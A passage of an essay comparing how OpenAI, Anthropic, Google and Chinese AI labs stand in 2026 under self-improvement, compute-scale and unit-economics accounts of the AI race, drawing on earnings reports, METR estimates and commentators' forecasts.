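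## Which firms each account favours

The self-improvement account favours the lab with the best automated researcher, the industrial-scale account favours the one with the most compute, and the unit-economics account favours the one that sells useful work most cheaply. No company is clearly first on all three.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. OpenAI spent much of that year on other projects, announcing a video generator, a web browser, a device and shopping features for ChatGPT. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff they were in a "code red" and cancelled what she called side quests.

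Alberto Romero, the newsletter writer who revived the idea of escape velocity, thinks OpenAI made the cuts because Anthropic's research had begun to speed up. Simo herself pointed to Anthropic's gains among business customers. Both are reasons for OpenAI to focus on Codex, the coding agent that it sells to businesses and that its own researchers also use.

OpenAI used more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, and its agents now run for more hours than its staff work. Its models also do well in outside tests of AI research. In October, researchers published RSI Arena, which gave ten agents a budget and asked them to turn a model that hadn't been trained for chat into an assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median 76% of the gap to a professionally trained version, as the blogger The Random Archivist reports in *2027*. But Claude Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's NanoGPT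 tests, so the outside evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better automated researcher.

Money is OpenAI's main weakness. It lost $20.9 billion from operations in 2025, and at that rate it would lose another $28 billion between November 2026 and March 2028. Investors have to cover such losses and OpenAI's compute contracts, which are growing much faster than the losses. Consumer revenue may not help much, since only 2.2% of American households are willing to pay for an AI subscription, according to a figure Romero cites.

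OpenAI's prospectus could change this assessment. If it shows that revenue in 2026 covered most of OpenAI's compute costs, the company's dependence on investors will look temporary. If OpenAI has to postpone its share sale or accept a much lower valuation, it may be unable to pay for the experiments an automated researcher would need.

### Anthropic

Anthropic concentrated on coding, agents and business customers earlier than its rivals. A model that writes good software for a bank can also write training code for its successor, so the same improvement brings in revenue and speeds up research. Anthropic is also the only lab with a published outside estimate of how much its progress has accelerated. METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

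John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for his work at DeepMind, left for Anthropic in 2026 with his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, according to Turing Post's *Denouncing Bullshit*.

A company this focused has less to fall back on if another coding agent becomes better or cheaper. In July, Romero judged GPT-5.6 Sol better value than Anthropic's models and reported that insiders preferred Codex to Claude Code. He also expected people to claim the opposite a month later.

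The more serious objection is that Anthropic buys much of its compute from competitors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own models, and together they account for roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's $900 billion or so in commitments. They are unlikely to cut off a customer that pays this much, but they could decline to sell it more. If Anthropic's compute grew 1.5-fold in a year while OpenAI's quadrupled, and their methods were equally good, Anthropic would lose about 6 ECI points relative to OpenAI, or five months of progress at 15 points a year.

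Anthropic's position would look much weaker if Google kept most of its new TPUs for Gemini in 2027. It would look stronger if Claude's lead over OpenAI's models, which was small in November, grew steadily.

### Google

Google had a poor first eight months of 2026. In April its co-founder Sergey Brin told DeepMind's engineers in a memo that Gemini trailed Claude at agentic coding, according to Penchan, citing The Information. Google then delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro by months after refreshing its training data gave disappointing results, and eventually shelved the model. On 21 July the company released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller model that scored well below the leaders.

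Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to the public in mid-October. It announced Carbon on 28 October and had added Hydrogen and Neon by late November. Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index from its announcement until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it.

Google makes its own chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and earns large profits from its other businesses. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the operating income of Google's parent at $40.6 billion for the third quarter. Google can also reach more people than Anthropic. Its Gemini app has a billion users, and its own models handle almost 32 billion tokens a minute for developers, more than four times as many as a year earlier. These usage figures come from Alphabet's October earnings call, which 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026)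 published in Chinese translation.

Google's chatbot-like AI Mode doesn't yet earn as much per query as ordinary search. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from the 17% that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in July (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and managers said on the third-quarter call that AI Mode's lower earnings were one reason for the slowdown. If AI Mode replaces ordinary searches faster than Google can sell advertising in it, Google will weaken the business that pays for Gemini.

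Alphabet is also spending more than it brings in. Its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, the second negative quarter in a row, and it raised $28.7 billion in debt and $12.4 billion from share sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Its commitments now total $1.08 trillion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). But Alphabet could have avoided the third-quarter shortfall by cutting capital expenditure by 18%, while OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue in 2025 and could not have balanced its books so easily that year.

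DeepMind also competes with Google's cloud customers for chips. Pichai said a shortage of compute limited use of Argon after its launch, and Turing Post notes that reports on researchers who left Google often mention disputes over compute. A large rise in DeepMind's share of Google's chips would be the best evidence of a change. Without that, Google could own more compute than anyone else and still give its researchers less than they need.

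### Did Google leave the race on purpose?

Romero proposed another explanation for Google's slow year in July 2026. In his view Google hadn't fallen behind but had withdrawn. The argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic expect coding agents to automate AI research, and expect this to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as people at everything.
2. Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, considers this a detour or even a dead end. He favours world models, which simulate the real world instead of only predicting text.
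3. Hassabis is steering Google towards world models.
4. Google can afford to wait, because its other businesses can subsidise AI for years.

Romero calls this informed speculation and says Google won't confirm it.

Hassabis's remarks partly support the second step. In May 2025 he said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and that Google should also push existing techniques to their limit (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). In a later interview quoted by Turing Post, he said he was spending most of his research time on world models. But he also listed agents, memory and reliability as interests and called Gemini a key component of an eventual AGI system.

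Someone can believe that today's models lack something important and still want to automate research with them. Romero himself explains that OpenAI and Anthropic expect better models to find any new designs that AGI requires.

The evidence is strongly against the third step. Turing Post lists what Google did in the months before and around Romero's essay. Google set up a team to catch up in coding agents, and Brin told staff that the aim was AI that could improve itself. Google moved Jumper to that team before he left. It broke up the group behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, and reassigned most of the original authors to Gemini. Pichai also announced Google's largest training run yet, for Gemini 4.

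Turing Post is a rival newsletter, its reply to Romero is openly angry, and several of these facts come from leaks to the press. But Brin's memo came three months before Romero's essay, so Google can't have changed course in response to the essay. Hassabis also doesn't control Google's strategy. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in August he handed over daily control of DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

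Google's leaders have since talked openly about self-improvement. In a discussion of Argon that Google published on 14 October, Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" and that researchers and models were building the next versions together. On the 28 October earnings call, Pichai said AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. He expected "continued acceleration because of RSI" over the next twelve months (Search Engine Journal, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis at DeepMind, partly credited self-improvement for the lab's recent progress but gave no figure for its contribution (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026).

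Google is still developing world models. It announced Genie 4 the day before the call, and Pichai described it as a building block for training robots and agents. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes Dream-RSI, a system in which DeepMind researchers combined the two approaches. It turns an agent's past explorations into a simulator, then tries thousands of search strategies there without repeating the expensive experiments. If this works for AI research, world models could ease the shortage of compute for experiments. But a simulator built from old experiments may be least reliable for new ideas, which matter most.

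Romero was probably right that Hassabis has a broader research programme than his rivals, but wrong that Google had chosen to leave the race. Google was behind and trying to catch up.

### What Google has measured

Google's safety report on Argon, published the same week as Brin's remarks, is much more cautious than those remarks. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rates the risk of such acceleration as low for now, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind based this assessment partly on a survey of twelve senior managers and specialists.

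AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, a share close to Anthropic's. But in September agents handled only 11.9% of code changes without human edits, up from 7.5% in April. Argon solved about half the tasks in an internal test.

DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and compute rather than AI-driven research.

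Pichai's claim could still be true, because Argon may have made a difference after DeepMind collected its data. He called Argon a huge inflection point for programming inside Google. His main figures were 35% more code delivered and 30% fewer errors, but they are for the Chrome, advertising and search teams (The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*), which don't build Gemini.

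Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improvement, gave more relevant evidence when he wrote that a team working on the later stages of training had started asking for more use of Argon instead of more chips. If such requests are common, some of Google's researchers are short of help with their work rather than compute for experiments. However, this is one team's request, and Jain's report of it reflects well on his own programme.

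AlphaEvolve, an older Google system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one program used in training Gemini by 23%. This cut total training time by only about 1%, so that program must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total. Google needs many such gains, or a few in larger parts of the process, to release its models noticeably sooner.

### Chinese labs

Chinese developers are weakest under the industrial-scale account because they have much less compute. This also limits them under the self-improvement account if research needs large experiments. They have still built large models despite a shortage of chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion of them for each request, so it costs far less to run than its size suggests.

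They do best on price. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash. Artificial Analysis estimates, according to Turing Post, that an average benchmark task cost $3.15 with Claude Fable 5, $1.86 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.03 with V4-Flash. V4-Flash was clearly weaker than the other two and about as good as Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Parallel attempts could make up some of the difference. A customer could run V4-Flash 62 times for the price of one attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. This works only if V4-Flash sometimes solves the task and the customer can identify the good answer cheaply.

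When a lab releases a model openly, customers can run it on their own hardware, so the lab can keep its scarce chips for research. But cloud companies can also sell the model without sharing their revenue, so a popular open model may do little to pay for its successor. Under the self-improvement account, publishing a model also gives every rival the same automated researcher.

It is hard to tell how much Chinese labs depend on learning from American models. If the leading American labs withheld their best models for a year and the Chinese lag grew by nearly a year, that would show that Chinese labs had kept close mostly by copying. If the lag stayed at seven months, that would show that they are much stronger competitors than their chip supply suggests.

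### The firms compared

| | Self-improvement | Industrial scale | Unit economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong: heavy use of research agents and a dated goal for automating research | Strong: most compute in use at the end of 2025, though it rents nearly all of it | Uncertain: large losses in 2025 and no later accounts |
| Anthropic | Strong: METR measured faster progress and attributed most of it to AI | Moderate: long contracts, but several suppliers are competitors | Strong: high margins and customers who keep spending more |
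| Google | Moderate: talented researchers and ample chips, but no clear speed-up by September | Strongest: makes its own chips and owns the most compute | Strong: can sell cheaply, though AI Mode earns less than ordinary search |
| Chinese labs | Weak: too few chips for many large experiments, and open models help rivals | Weakest: far less compute | Mixed: very low prices, but open release gives away sales |

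SpaceX and Meta also have the money to build at Google's scale, but neither has yet shown that it can turn that spending into the best model.

### When conditions combine

If self-improvement is strong but research needs large experiments, the favoured firm changes, because compute available for research then matters more than total compute. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The same share of its fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 790,000 H100 equivalents. To match that, OpenAI would have had to devote 45% of its compute to the same purposes, and DeepMind 50%. Neither publishes its share, so Anthropic may have had the most research compute of the three despite having the smallest fleet.

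Google could overtake both. By Epoch AI's estimates, it owned roughly 1.4 to 2.4 million H100 equivalents that DeepMind wasn't using. If DeepMind already matched Anthropic's research compute, a million more would give it 2.3 times Anthropic's. At the usual return to training compute, that would add about 5 ECI points, or more with a strong self-improvement loop.

But Google has already sold much of its future capacity. Its cloud business has $561 billion of orders and expects to deliver a little over 55% of them within two years. DeepMind is therefore more likely to gain from chips that Google has yet to install, and Google would have to turn down customers to give it those chips.

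A different firm would lead if AI researchers needed few large experiments and labs could keep their methods secret, because the timing of automation would then decide which lab was ahead. One AI Futures Project projection has a median date of July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, eight months before OpenAI's target. If Anthropic and OpenAI started level, but Anthropic reached that point in July 2027 and OpenAI in March 2028, Anthropic would be 10 ECI points ahead by the later date. This assumes that automation would double each lab's pace from 15 to 30 points a year.

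After that the gap would stay at 10 points, or four months of progress at the new pace, unless each lab's progress kept accelerating. OpenAI would be the favourite if it beat its deadline or if Anthropic's date slipped.

If AI speeds up research but new methods spread within months, Google has the advantage. In the earlier model of copying, if copying alone would halve the gap every three months, a leader working at twice the follower's pace ended up only two months ahead. Most customers would wait that long for a cheaper model. Google can keep prices low for years and offer each new model to a billion people, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have less time to earn back what each generation cost. Chinese labs would keep up technically but might struggle to earn enough from their models. Anthropic would suffer less than OpenAI if its business customers stayed after its technical lead had gone,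 as they have so far.

A weak loop and a severe shortage of chips would favour firms that already had compute at a fixed cost: Google, which owns its compute, and Anthropic, which has long contracts. Chinese labs would probably lose the most ground, because their low margins would matter little once chips made up most of the price. Alphabet might earn more than any other AI company in this case without having the best model.

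Investors could also lose patience before any lab automated its research. OpenAI would be the most exposed. Anthropic has about $211 billion after its share sale, but it owes payments on its contracts even if its revenue stops growing. Alphabet could cut its spending and still make a profit. This is the clearest case for Google, which would not need an advantage in AI.

### What commentators and investors expect

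The heads of AI companies make the boldest claims, and they gain if investors believe them. Altman said in July that we are now "in the singularity", the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has said the same since January. Dario Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". According to Axios, AI still can't repeatedly build stronger successors with minimal human guidance, and people choose the research goals and check the results.

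On 12 October, two weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, its co-founder Jack Clark said that full self-improvement was more likely in 2027 than in 2028, the year he had previously chosen. His reason was that models were getting better at judging which experiments to run. On TasteVal, a test of this ability, one measure based on experimental compute had recently doubled about every three months. A stricter measure, the quality reached on a fixed budget, took 14.6 months to double, according to The Random Archivist. Clark's date is much more plausible on the first measure than on the second.

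The AI Futures Project does not sell AI models, but it became known for a scenario in which AI research becomes automated in 2027. All six of its researchers now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They moved their dates earlier mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic, so their forecast depends heavily on evidence from one company.

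Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has said that recursive self-improvement is a key part of the case for the industry's spending, according to The Information's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. He is defending his employer's budget, but his argument also implies that ordinary sales of AI may not justify all the data centres if self-improvement disappoints.

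Stock-market investors were less enthusiastic about that budget. Alphabet's shares fell by about 9% to 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October, although cloud revenue had doubled. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, and its finance chief expects capital expenditure to rise significantly next year (TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). A consultant writing for Search Engine Journal disagreed with the sell-off and has no doubt that Google will thrive. She earns her living advising businesses on Google search and uses Gemini for most of her work.

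Venture investors are betting that a newcomer can automate research too. Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding for Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean started in August to automate machine-learning research. Google gave Discovery Loop money and computing power.

Alphabet can profit even if another company wins, because it owns stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX. Its investment losses of $8.7 billion in the third quarter show how much these holdings can affect its results. CNBC linked the losses to both companies, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), while TheWrap mentions only SpaceX. At the offer price, a 10% rise in Anthropic's shares would add about $15 billion to the value of Alphabet's stake, more than the $11.1 billion Google's cloud business earned that quarter.
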